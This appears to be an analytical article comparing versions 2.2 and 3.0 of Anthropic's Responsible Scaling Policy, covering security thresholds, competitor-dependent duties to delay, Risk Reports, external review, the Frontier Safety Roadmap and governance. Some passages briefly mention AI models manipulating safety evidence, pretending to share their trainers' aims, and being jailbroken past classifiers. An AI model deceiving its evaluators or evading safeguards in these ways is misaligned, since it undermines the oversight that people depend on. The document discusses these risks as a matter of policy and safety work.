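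For models at this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It wants to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of theft, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and faulty training. It will test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, partly by examining their internal workings. It also aims to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Some of these goals are demanding, but Anthropic could complete the security research without producing a system that would stop a state from stealing the weights.

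The recommendations to the industry are stricter, and in some ways stricter than version 2.2 had been:

- Even teams backed by the most capable states should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. This would probably require security roughly at RAND SL4.
- Malicious employees with the highest level of access should not be able to use the model for catastrophic harm either. The controls should apply to everyone, including the chief executive.
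- The developer should show that the model has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Since AI may have produced much of the evidence, the developer must consider whether AI has also manipulated it.

The ASL-3 security standard, by contrast, had excluded sophisticated insiders. The level of security Anthropic recommends also depends on international politics. Developers and states that joined a credible safety regime would not need to defend their model weights against one another, so their security would have to withstand only the strongest attackers outside the regime.

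Mowshowitz argues that all of these measures miss the main danger, which is that AI research could speed up so much that people lose control of its results. He is partly right, because nothing in either column limits how quickly a developer uses a model to build the next one. But checking a model for dangerous goals could prevent it from building dangerous successors, and good records could help people notice if it tried.

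### How Anthropic now decides

Anthropic also weighed risks against benefits for version 2.2, but it did so when it set the standards, and its executives then only had to apply them.

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) weigh risks against benefits case by case. Each Risk Report must explain whether Anthropic believes its models' benefits justify the risks, and why. The two executives approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" about development and deployment. No finding about a model automatically decides the outcome, so they could proceed despite a high risk or wait despite a low one.

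If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, the Board and the LTBT must also approve the report. Otherwise the executives only have to share their decision promptly and no longer have to do so beforehand.

Anthropic first applied the new rule in February 2026. It judged the risk to be low or very low in all four categories, and concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefit it cited was that continued development kept the company in a position to do potentially useful things. The conclusion was easy to reach because the risks were so low. Later cases will be harder, and this kind of benefit will not help much in distinguishing acceptable models from unacceptable ones, because almost any model that keeps Anthropic competitive provides it. Those decisions will depend mainly on how much risk the executives will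 accept, and Anthropic has not set a limit.

Version 3.0 sets no fixed standard that a model must meet before release, but the RSO still has to approve relevant development and deployment decisions. Mowshowitz's most serious complaint, that nothing has to happen before Anthropic can release a model, is therefore slightly overstated. Risk Reports follow their own schedule of every three to six months, so Anthropic can release a model between them and publish an update to the analysis.

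Version 3.0 also drops some of the requirements to prepare for a pause. In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to develop procedures for stopping training when a model reached a threshold, to run exercises to test them, and to prepare its staff for the possibility. Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but Mowshowitz worries that without such preparation the company will not seriously consider it.

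### The hypothetical case under version 3.0

Suppose again that Anthropic has just finished training a model that may have reached the threshold for automated research, and that Anthropic's security would stop criminal groups but not a determined state. Anthropic's commitments about competitors could still require a delay in some situations, but this example leaves those commitments aside for now.

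Anthropic first has to decide whether the model could double the rate of AI progress. If the executives are unsure, the model does not count as highly capable, but Anthropic still has to discuss the threat in its next Risk Report, including the evidence on both sides.

If they conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic has to maintain its ASL-3 protections, work towards the goals in its Roadmap, and report whether it believes it meets the recommended standard for such a model. Here it would have to report that it does not, because its security is well below SL4.

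The chief executive and the RSO then decide what to do. If they think the benefits justify the risks, they can keep the weights on the company's existing systems, use the model for research, release it, and start training a more capable one. Version 2.2 would not have allowed Anthropic even to store this model under its current security. The executives could still choose to isolate the weights or stop training until security improved. The missing security would be a reason to do so, possibly a very strong one, but the policy would no longer require it.

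### Did Anthropic lower its existing protections?

Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic kept its existing protections and weakened only its commitment to stronger ones in the future. This is a fair reading as far as the existing protections are concerned. Anthropic promises to maintain measures at least as robust as the ones it had, and nothing in version 3.0 permits it to remove the classifiers or security controls because a rival has weaker ones.

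Anthropic kept the protections but not the whole standard behind them. In version 2.2, the ASL-3 security standard named the kinds of attackers Anthropic had to resist, and executives had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. Version 3.0 instead promises "a number of noteworthy security controls", whose details may change. Anthropic could replace one control with another and sincerely believe that security was just as good, but outsiders would find that harder to check.

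Version 3.0 also dropped some duties that already applied, including the duty to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2 and the rule on when to test a model in full. These duties did not themselves stop anyone from misusing or stealing a model, so their removal does not contradict Williams and Freund. But it means version 3.0 changed more than the treatment of future models.

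Version 3.0 weakens future protections most clearly for automated research, where version 2.2 firmly required at least ASL-4 security, subject to the escape clause. The new recommendations make it much clearer what adequate protection would involve than the unwritten ASL-4 standard did, and they specify a level of security. But Anthropic can now fall short of that level indefinitely without breaking its policy.

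Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 also leaves unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep the protections it does promise. If its classifiers stopped working against a new kind of jailbreak, for example, Anthropic would breach its commitment to maintain them. Version 2.2 set out what to do next, from interim measures to withdrawing the model. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to track and report notable lapses, but leaves the response to the chief executive and the RSO.

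## How do competitors' actions now affect Anthropic's obligations?

Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. Anthropic must delay if it is clearly ahead and cannot yet show that its most capable model is safe. It must also delay if every competitor at the same level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. The policy does not require a delay if even one competitor at that level lacks strong safety measures, or if Anthropic cannot tell whether it has them.

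### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic sets out these duties in Appendix A, along with a weaker promise to adopt good protections that its competitors already use.

| Scenario | Conditions | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
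| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | No |

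Both duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those able to double the pace of AI progress. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon but could not speed up AI progress that much, Anthropic would have to apply its ASL-3 protections, but Appendix A would not oblige it to wait for stronger ones, however far ahead of its competitors it was.

When Anthropic is in the lead, its argument for safety must follow its own recommendations to the industry, including security at roughly RAND SL4. Until Anthropic can make that argument, it must hold back both development and release as far as needed to contain the risk.

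The delay can also end without any improvement in safety, because it lasts only while Anthropic believes that its lead is significant. If the nearest competitor were eight months behind and Anthropic considered a lead under two months insignificant, a complete halt in development would last about six months. Karnofsky thought that security against state-backed attackers might require a pause of years, so Anthropic would probably lose its lead before achieving that security, though six extra months of safety work could still be valuable.

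This scenario is also easier to leave than to enter. The duty begins only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model, but it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. At both points, doubt about a competitor's progress is a reason to continue development.

If the competitor that catches up has strong safety measures, Anthropic may have to keep waiting until it matches them. This delay has no time limit, but Anthropic is measured against the competitor's overall risk reduction, so it could make up for weaker security with, for example, better monitoring of its models. The appendix doesn't specify what happens if competitors' protections differ. "Meet or exceed" most naturally means that Anthropic has to match the best of them.

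The duty to match competitors applies only if all of them can make a strong argument for safety. Suppose Anthropic has five relevant competitors and an 80 percent chance of finding strong evidence about each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding it for all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Real developers influence one another, so the chances would not be independent, but a single exception would still end the duty.

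The promise to adopt better protections is broader because it does not depend on having a highly capable model. If a competitor built a classifier that stopped many more jailbreaks at the same cost, Anthropic would have to try to match it right away. Williams and Freund consider this a valuable addition that could encourage companies to compete on safety, and they want other companies to copy it. However, outsiders would find it hard to show that Anthropic had not made a "significant effort". The promise also excludes protections that would cost Anthropic more than the competitor. For example, a company that owns its data centres might be able to secure them more cheaply than one that rents.

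In the remaining case, a competitor has a comparable model, or soon will, and protects it badly. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, because it is not clearly in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. It also has no duty to delay if it doesn't know how capable a competitor's models are or how well the competitor protects them. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. Developers keep their unreleased models and many of their security measures secret, so this may be the usual situation.

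### How accurate were the news reports?

City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a potentially dangerous model "if a competitor has already released a similar system". GigaLaw's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment*, an item in a legal news digest, said the condition was that a competitor had released "a comparable or superior model". Neither Appendix A nor any other part of version 3.0 contains such a clause.

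The reports are roughly right about the lead scenario, since a competitor that releases a similar model has usually ended Anthropic's lead. But they make the policy sound weaker than it is in one respect. If all competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic would still have to match them after such a release, and delay until it did.

In other respects, the reports make the policy sound stronger than it is. The duty to delay can end without a competitor releasing anything, because it lasts only while Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, even for internal use alone. City AM's wording also suggests that Anthropic would still stop work on any dangerous model if no competitor had a similar one, but Appendix A requires this only for highly capable models.

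Version 2.2 required a pause only if the necessary security was missing, though GigaLaw also reported that Anthropic had previously paused work on a model if it could be classified as dangerous.

A Bloomberg report, published in The Star as *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026), is closer to the text. It said that Anthropic would no longer delay dangerous development "if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor". This correctly makes the condition depend on Anthropic's belief about its lead, and it does not mention a release. But it omits the duty to match safe competitors, which can apply when Anthropic has no lead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) quotes the sentence about the lead and accurately describes the change as a narrowing of the conditions for delay.

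*Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, by Duffy and Eadicicco for CNN, reported that the company was loosening its core safety principle "in response to competition" and adopting a nonbinding framework. "Nonbinding" describes the Frontier Safety Roadmap well, since Anthropic does not treat the roadmap's goals as hard commitments. It fits Appendix A less well, because Anthropic writes there that it "will delay" if the conditions hold, although the whole policy is voluntary and Anthropic can amend it.

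### Strict rules with an exception, or a list of duties?

Under version 2.2, Anthropic started from strong protections, but an escape clause let it weaken them if a competitor without similar protections reached a threshold. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 reverses this default, so Anthropic now starts from weaker protections and adopts stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

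This also reverses the effect of not knowing what competitors are doing. Under version 2.2, Anthropic needed a reason to think a rival was dangerous before it could depart from its own rules. Under version 3.0, it needs strong or clear evidence about its competitors before it has any duty to delay. Suppose Anthropic has concluded that the model from the earlier examples can double the pace of AI progress, and its security would stop criminal groups but not a determined state.

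If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will reach the same capability level for at least a year, version 2.2, on its most reasonable reading, requires it to stop until it has at least ASL-4 security. The escape clause doesn't apply because no rival is near the threshold. Version 3.0 also requires a delay, but Anthropic can resume with the same inadequate security once it believes its lead is no longer significant.

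Now suppose two competitors are about to finish similar models, and both have given strong evidence that they can keep those models safe, including from theft by states. Anthropic must again stop under version 2.2, since the escape clause covers only rivals without equivalent measures. Under version 3.0, it must also delay until its overall protection is as good as theirs. The result is much the same, though Anthropic might be able to resume sooner under version 3.0 if it made up for weaker security in some other way.

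The versions differ most if one of the two competitors discloses almost nothing about its safety measures. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would still have to stop unless it invoked the escape clause. To invoke it, Anthropic would have to claim that the secretive competitor lacks equivalent measures and poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might be able to do this on thin evidence, but it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and campaign for regulation. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would have no duty to delay and would not have to claim anything about the competitor.

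If Anthropic knew that the competitor was careless, the outcome could be the same under both versions, because version 2.2 would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards and version 3.0 would not require the delay. Version 3.0 is therefore a larger change for people who expected Anthropic to keep to the strict rules unless it had good evidence against a rival than for people who expected it to use the escape clause readily.

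Anthropic can still delay when Appendix A does not require it to. The current text, version 3.4, leaves the three scenarios unchanged but says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to improve safety in other cases too. On 30 November 2026, the company announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its latest model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said the aim was to meet a higher standard of safety and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic had stated in a securities filing earlier that month that it had met its threshold for automated research. The conditions about competitors may therefore already matter in practice.

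### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Competitors can also affect a decision when Appendix A does not apply. Anthropic might conclude that a model is dangerous but adds little to the danger from other companies' models. Version 3.0 imposes extra duties on Anthropic when it relies on this argument from marginal risk.

Anthropic must first acknowledge the absolute risk, even if it thinks its own contribution is small. If it judges that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, the Risk Report has to cover four more subjects:

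- how the abilities and protections of Anthropic's current and future models compare with those of relevant competitors, as far as it knows;
- how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or developing more capable ones, including benefits for safety research and policy;
- what it has done to alert the public and to encourage regulation, including its contacts with policymakers and other developers.

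If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the Board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report. Version 3.0 gives the LTBT no other veto.

Version 2.2's escape clause was stricter about advocacy, because it required Anthropic to campaign for regulation, while version 3.0 only requires it to describe the steps it took. But version 3.0 makes Anthropic's reasoning more visible, because Anthropic must acknowledge the risk and compare itself with competitors in a Risk Report, which it publishes with some redactions.

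Arguments from marginal risk have a general problem. Suppose four companies offer models that are equally useful to a terrorist and equally easy to jailbreak. If any one company withdrew its model, the terrorist could use another, so each company could truthfully claim that it adds almost nothing to the risk. Yet if all four withdrew, the danger from these models would disappear. Anthropic's definition partly deals with this, because it counts only the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. If the four companies could agree on better protections, the risk from the other three would be avoidable. Anthropic would have to judge whether such an agreement was realistic.

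Williams and Freund argue that relying on the escape clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to understate its marginal contribution to risk. Some of that incentive remains in version 3.0, since a small contribution still helps justify going ahead. Requiring approval when marginal risk played a major role in the decision counteracts this incentive, but the rule does not specify who decides whether it played such a role. Since the RSO interprets the policy, one of the two executives seeking approval might also decide whether they need it.

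Whether approval is required also depends on the kind of argument Anthropic makes for proceeding, not on how high the risk is. If the executives accept a high risk because they expect very large benefits, without relying on competitors' actions, they don't need approval from the Board or the Trust. Requiring approval for any decision to proceed at high absolute risk would close this gap.

### Are the conditions too vague?

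Appendix A does not define "significant lead" or "soon", or specify which companies count as competitors. Two executives could disagree about whether a four-month lead is significant without either misreading the policy. Anthropic makes these judgements itself, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to decide that its lead is small. Outsiders would find these judgements hard to check because they know even less than Anthropic does about its competitors' unreleased models.

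Karnofsky largely accepts this description. He regards the commitments as a signal of Anthropic's intentions rather than an ambitious attempt to solve a coordination problem, and he thinks their benefits and downsides are both fairly low. He writes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know what protections its competitors have, or even how capable their models are during training or internal use.

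He opposes a firmer rule for the same reason. If Anthropic promised to pause unless it had positive evidence that its competitors were not taking a particular precaution, a lack of information alone could force it into a very costly pause. This could happen even if nobody thought the pause would be good for the company or the world. After working with version 2.2, he prefers that Anthropic make fewer commitments when it does not understand well what they could require. He does not rule out stricter ones in a later version.

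Karnofsky still expects the commitments to have some effect. If Anthropic found a way to be confident that its models would not cause a catastrophe on their own, he expects it would publish the evidence or offer to share it privately with the relevant companies. Competitors with similar policies could then no longer use Anthropic as an excuse for weak protections. He thinks the commitments could do a good deal to prevent a race to the bottom if all the relevant companies behaved this way. That would require other companies to adopt similar commitments and be willing to disclose evidence about their own safety.

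His reply is a convincing objection to automatic pauses, but it does not justify all of the vagueness. Anthropic could give a rough range for a significant lead, or list the kinds of evidence about competitors it would accept. It could also state in each Risk Report which scenario, if any, it believes applies, and why. Version 3.0 requires a comparison with competitors only when Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify proceeding at a high level of industry-wide risk. Otherwise, if the company decides it has no duty to delay, it does not have to publish that decision or its reasons. Requiring an explanation would let outsiders check its reasoning without committing the company to a pause it might regret.

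## What must Anthropic now publish, and who checks it?

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to maintain a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic writes both documents and grades its own progress. It must bring in an outside reviewer only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

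### What a Risk Report contains

In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain how the evidence about its models led it to decide to go ahead. It describes the threat models it considered, which are the specific ways an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe, and explains how it chose them. For each AI model, it presents its tests and other evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, and describes the protections in place and how well they work.

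Anthropic then assesses the absolute risk that each threat still poses after those protections. It must say whether it believes it has crossed any threshold in its recommendations to the industry and, where relevant, whether its protections meet the recommended standard. It must also assess the overall risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and outline how it plans to monitor and reduce it. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic said it hoped publicising the gaps between its protections and its recommendations would contribute to better public policy.

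Each report also covers what has happened since the last one, including notable changes to Anthropic's protections, missed Roadmap goals, and decisions to start using a powerful new model internally. Anthropic must discuss whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned.

This makes it harder for Anthropic to quietly drop a protection it has described in a Risk Report. The company must keep the protection or report the change, and it should try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. Karnofsky saw a similar effect after Anthropic wrote a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. When colleagues discussed changing the classifiers or exempting a customer from them, someone would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update.

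### Which models it covers, and when

Each Risk Report covers every model that is publicly available when the report is published. It also covers a model used only inside Anthropic if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically. Williams and Freund welcome the inclusion of internal models because a model can be dangerous before its release. The requirement does not cover models that Anthropic is still training or only storing, although someone could steal those too.

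Anthropic does not time the reports to model releases, but if it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. For an internal model, the discussion is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model falls within the report's scope.

Suppose a Risk Report comes out on 1 March, and on 1 April Anthropic starts using a much stronger model for its research. If the company concludes on 20 April that the model is in scope, it has until 20 May to publish the discussion and until 1 September to publish the next full report. The 30 days run from Anthropic's conclusion, so a slower assessment would also delay publication. Mowshowitz thinks three to six months is a long time between reports when new models appear every two months, but he became more comfortable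 with the schedule once he understood that these updates would fill the gaps.

Anthropic may redact the public version to comply with the law, protect trade secrets and other intellectual property, keep dangerous information from attackers, or protect people's privacy. It aims to redact little, but may also redact material for other reasons. Version 3.0 did not require the company to show where it had removed something, but Anthropic added that requirement in version 3.4.

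### How Risk Reports differ from the old reports

Under version 2.2, Anthropic wrote Capability Reports to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold, and Safeguards Reports to argue that its protections met the required standard. It published only summaries of these, when it deployed a model. If it did not release a model publicly, it expected to share details of its tests with a US government agency instead. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which contain the full argument apart from redactions and cover all relevant models together, including some that customers cannot use.

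Anthropic also has less to lose by being candid. Under version 2.2, if the case in a report failed, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards or restrict the model, which gave it a reason to find that the case succeeded. Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier in a Risk Report, which only has to describe the risk, whatever its level. However, a bad finding no longer triggers those requirements by itself.

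Version 3.0 is less specific about how Anthropic must test its models. It drops the requirement to test versions without safety training and to fine-tune them at least minimally to bring out their abilities. Anthropic now promises only to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to share what it finds. It can continue the old tests, but it could switch to less thorough ones without clearly breaking the policy.

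### When an outsider must review the report

Anthropic must complete an external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is also "significantly redacted".

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research, which for now means it could double the pace of AI progress.

A report is significantly redacted if Anthropic has removed information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk. The omissions must be serious enough that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with Anthropic's conclusions. Any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the Board or the LTBT can make this judgement, so the two executives cannot avoid a review by deciding that the redactions are minor. Version 3.0 gives the Board and the LTBT no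 comparable say over whether a model is highly capable.

Anthropic could therefore publish a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold without outside review. It could also skip the review for a highly capable model if it published nearly everything. The second exception is easier to defend, because outsiders could check the argument themselves.

Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with the Board and the LTBT. Reviewers need significant experience testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and should know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. They also need incentives to be candid, which rules out a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

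The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and everyone above them in the chain of command must have no financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may be a relative, romantic partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic.

The rules still allow a reviewer to earn much of its income from AI companies, as long as it doesn't depend on them entirely. Karnofsky mentions another difficulty, which is that many Anthropic employees are part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that are candidates to do the reviews.

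Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the Board and the LTBT, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It can withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information and sound reasoning, explains any disagreement with the main claims, and recommends ways to reduce the risk further. The reviewer also judges the redactions, including whether the redacted material is relevant to those disagreements.

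Reviewers may not publish confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise, Anthropic does not restrict what they publish, and they can criticise the company's conduct during the review.

The review comes after the main decision, because the chief executive and the RSO approve a report before it goes to the Board. A reviewer who meets the deadline could still deliver comments 37 days after the Board receives the report, and Anthropic might be selling the model by then. Mowshowitz worries that reviews will come too late to matter. Anthropic says it will try to have them finished before the Board and the Trust review the report, and that it may later require this.

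Karnofsky defends the narrow requirement by arguing that external review is risky for Anthropic and almost untried. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and have considerable credibility, partly because Anthropic had chosen it. If its criticism were unreasonable, Anthropic could hardly respond publicly without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers are also hard to find, and government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a particular company's practices. He thinks committing to reviews at a later stage pushes Anthropic to gain experience now and shows potential reviewers that there will be demand for their work. But he writes that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower, and that Anthropic chose the current one partly for lack of time.

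Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could simply start the reviews, since they do not coincide with releases or block them. This does not fully answer Karnofsky, who is worried about unfair criticism, not delays. Still, his argument is a better case for a trial period than for such a high threshold. Anthropic could have promised to have every report reviewed from a set date, which would have given it time to find reviewers without making the requirement depend on its own assessment of a model. It was already running pilots in February 2026, and METR has since reviewed several Risk Reports.

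### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Roadmap contains dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. All full-time employees, the Board and the LTBT can read the full version, and the public gets a redacted one. Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. If it misses one, it must disclose this in the next Risk Report but does not have to delay a model.

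Karnofsky still expects the goals to motivate people, because missing one would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he tries to beat his own record rather than the world record.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met; two projects begun |
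| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met; no follow-up goal |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Logged as met on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than all bug bounty participants combined | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
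| Keep central records of all critical AI development and analyse them with AI | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Make a large number of security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with two areas added |

The two goals Anthropic reported meeting in April were easy. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and revised targets, the company had been highly confident of achieving both. One required it only to choose and begin some security projects. The other required a report on which customers should be able to have Anthropic keep none of their data, a practice that protects privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished the report on 29 March, but outsiders cannot read it. On 5 May, the company announced that it would not set a new goal on the subject, because a major project was already under way and other internal processes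 would ensure that it progressed.

One of the security projects was a small-scale model of how Anthropic could work under extreme security, with isolated networks and strict physical controls. In May, Anthropic postponed the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September to free people for the broader security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and tested how much they would slow its work, but had not focused on physical security. Anthropic says it "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal.

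The other project produced a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered the model. Anthropic is running a prototype on its production systems.

The result for the jailbreak goal was the most convincing, because the test was fairly concrete and the margin was large. Anthropic compared an automated system with human participants in bug bounties that ran between April and September 2026. Both tried to get past three generations of classifiers on the same eight questions, which gave 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It needed one to two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. However, the comparison covered only biological weapons, though the original goal also included chemical weapons, and Anthropic itself judged that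 it had met the goal.

The outcome was weaker for the alignment goal, which concerned Claude's constitution, a document that describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic kept the public text up to date, tested its models against it and used evidence from the models' internal workings. It had also promised to thoroughly test its arguments that the models were safe, for example by trying its methods on deliberately misaligned models, but it did less of this than it had intended. It also ran a new check on a sample of training data, but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

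Dropping a check that finds nothing new may be a sensible use of resources. The shortfall in testing Anthropic's safety arguments looks more like a missed goal. Anthropic retired the whole goal instead of setting a later date, while it considers which alignment goals would be most effective. That left the October Roadmap with no dated goal for alignment, one of its four areas, weeks before Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic also added two policy goals. A proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access is due on 15 December 2026. Options for controlling the pace of AI development are due on 15 January 2027, though Anthropic may instead publish its reasons for not making a proposal.

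### Changes to governance

Version 3.0 gives employees more information and better ways to report violations, but removes several duties to warn others and prepare for emergencies.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Anthropic notifies an agency if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | No counterpart |
| Emergencies | Procedures and exercises for pauses, security incidents and severe jailbreaks | No counterpart |
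| Board and LTBT | Receive the decision and reports before deployment | Receive them promptly after the executives approve a Risk Report |
| Staff access to reports | Summaries for regular-clearance staff; fuller versions for some | Unredacted Risk Reports for all regular-clearance staff |
| Reporting violations | Anonymous reports to the RSO, with a route to the Board if they concern the RSO | Several possible recipients, including an executive who does not report to the RSO |
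| Public information about violations | Anthropic periodically releases information | Anthropic may give notice of substantiated, serious cases |
| Outside check of procedures | About once a year | About once a year |

Mowshowitz writes that the clauses on readiness and notification look "gone without replacement", and comparing the texts largely confirms this. Anthropic plans to tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to novel biological weapons, but that is general advice, not a warning about a particular model. Version 3.0 has no equivalent of the old emergency exercises, which covered thefts and jailbreaks as well as pauses. Anthropic could still run them, but if it stopped, it would be less likely to discover problems with its plans.

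Version 3.0 keeps the duty to inform the Board but weakens it. The duty now applies when a Risk Report is approved, so the policy does not require the executives to tell the Board about a model released between reports.

Version 3.0 strengthens the rules on reporting violations. Anthropic must investigate each report promptly, document what it finds and update the Board every quarter, even on reports that turn out to be unfounded. If a report concerns the RSO, at least one Board member must receive it. A separate policy that Anthropic published in March 2026 lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Both versions of the RSP protect people who report violations from retaliation and bar Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

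Giving staff the full Risk Reports also lets them check the redactions and object if the public version is misleading. Anthropic later narrowed this access. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees must get the unredacted report, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff must get a minimally redacted one.

### Is Anthropic grading its own homework?

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that independent review is required only under narrow conditions. Until that changes, they write, the company will "effectively be grading its own homework". They suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals, and that it require Board approval to deploy models above a certain capability level. They also think Anthropic could help create suitable reviewers by committing to work with them.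 Karnofsky makes a similar argument about demand for reviewers, so he differs from Williams and Freund here mainly on how soon the commitment should take effect.

Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy forces Anthropic to write good reports or set demanding goals. He expects the pressure to come from outsiders, who can compare companies' documents instead of the promises in their policies if other companies publish the same kinds of document. A company with a vague report will then look worse than one with a detailed report. He writes that how much this matters will depend on how concerned people are about the risks of AI.

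Comparison can work well for public goals with clear results, such as the jailbreak test. It works less well for internal reports and redacted evidence, where a company can appear more thorough than it is. It also requires similar material from other companies, but when Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026, no other leading AI company gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed.

Anthropic has since gone beyond what the policy requires. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. This could correct some weaknesses of self-assessment, since METR can look for evidence that Anthropic left out of a report. But Anthropic could withdraw this access without amending the policy.

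## Why did Anthropic make the change?

Anthropic's main reason is that if it stopped development alone, developers with weaker protections would carry on, which could make the world less safe. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic adds that its tests had proved ambiguous, that the political climate had shifted against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards on its own. Karnofsky, however, writes that the change was first and foremost meant to fix design flaws in the old policy, which he thinks had begun to distort the company's planning and its judgement of risk.

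### Would a pause only help less careful developers?

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that society faces the total risk from all AI developers. If one developer paused to build protections while others went ahead without strong ones, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument is therefore a forecast, with no earlier pause to test it against.

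The forecast assumes that competitors would continue if Anthropic paused, that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading AI developers, and that a pause would not persuade governments to act.

Karnofsky is confident that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, though he does not name them. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement although both would be better off if both kept it. An enforceable agreement solves a prisoner's dilemma, but a company that would rather win the race than see everyone slow down has no reason to sign one, so only a government could make it stop. If Karnofsky is right, "collective action problem" is a slightly misleading name, since it implies that all the developers share an interest in restraint.

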